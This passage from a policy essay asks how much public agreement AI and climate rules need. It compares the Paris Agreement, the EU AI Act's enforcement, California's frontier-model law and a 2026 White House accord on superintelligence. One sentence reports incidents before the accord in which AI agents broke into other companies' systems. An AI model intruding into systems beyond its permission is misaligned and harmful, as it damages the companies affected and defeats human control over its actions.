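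The Paris approach lets a government that ranks climate change 20th sign the same document as one that ranks it first. That is why nearly every country joined, and also why the results are weak. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, partly because solar power became cheap, but existing policies would still take the world well past the agreement's limit of "well below" 2°C. The United States has also left twice under Donald Trump, most recently in January 2026. A country can join without making climate change a priority, but it may then do little or leave.

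### AI rules without a public demand for them

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few voters were thinking about AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text, and they added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. AI still wasn't a public priority in June 2025, when Trippenbach's colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

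The EU's AI Act looks like an incompletely theorised agreement. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Legislators who fear extinction could vote for that list because it covers loss of control, while those who think extinction is science fiction could vote for it because it covers threats to rights.

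The EU's AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order companies to fix problems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

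The Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Office sent AI companies formal requests for information. Some dealt with safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. A request for information is only an early step, but the Office can fine a company for a misleading answer.

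It is less certain whether the Office can do the job. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Legislators have also postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI says she expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Low salience may matter more now than when the law passed, because companies follow enforcement closely and hardly any voters would notice if it lapsed.

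California's law has a similar history. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for some disasters. He then asked a group of experts for advice and signed a milder law a year later. Large developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models must now publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. This is the "softening" that Kingdon describes, in which supporters revise a proposal until enough people will accept it.

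Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A legislator could support that definition without believing in any risk of extinction. Reaching this agreement meant accepting weak penalties. The state can seek at most $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

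The third example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies are to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of their board.

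Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. It is not legally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

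People could agree to the accord partly because it leaves so much open. Stix and Maas warned about this, though the accord's four layers are more definite than a promise of "responsible AI". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If another incident creates an opening, legislators will have a draft that six leading companies have already accepted. The companies could also use the accord to argue that no law is necessary.

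Rugaber and colleagues report that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. It took place five weeks before the midterm elections, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. So widespread concern can pressure politicians even when few voters call AI a top issue. But a ceremony may be enough to satisfy those voters, because people who aren't following the issue closely are unlikely to ask who chose the auditors.

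Trippenbach and colleagues' prediction fits what happened in Washington, where low public attention and a friendly administration led to self-regulation. It fits Brussels and Sacramento less well, since legislators there passed binding laws under similar conditions. Both outcomes are consistent with the research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. When most voters aren't paying attention, the result depends heavily on who holds office and which proposals they have ready.

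### Why money needs more agreement than rules

The policies that governments carried out most fully didn't need much public money. Companies bore most of the cost of replacing CFCs and passed some of it on to customers, who hardly noticed. The EU can supervise the world's leading AI companies with a few dozen specialists, though probably not very well. Universal health coverage needs public money for doctors, drugs and buildings every year, so its supporters have to secure funding again in every budget.

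Six policies are too few to prove a rule, and because all six got at least as far as agreement, we can't learn from them how many proposals failed because nobody thought them urgent. The American climate bill of 2009 failed in a year when healthcare came first. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people will accept a cheap rule for many different reasons but resist paying for something expensive unless they think it matters more than what they have to give up. When the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit COVID-19, hardly anyone doubted that the pandemic was among the country's most urgent problems.

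How much agreement a government needs on AI therefore depends on what it wants to do. Requiring outside tests of powerful models costs the public very little, and legislators could probably pass such a law while voters are thinking about prices. Spending several per cent of GDP on AI safety would need much broader agreement, as would a long halt to development that cost a country hundreds of billions of dollars. A government might start either one in the weeks after a disaster, but it would struggle to keep it going if most voters still thought the money belonged in hospitals.
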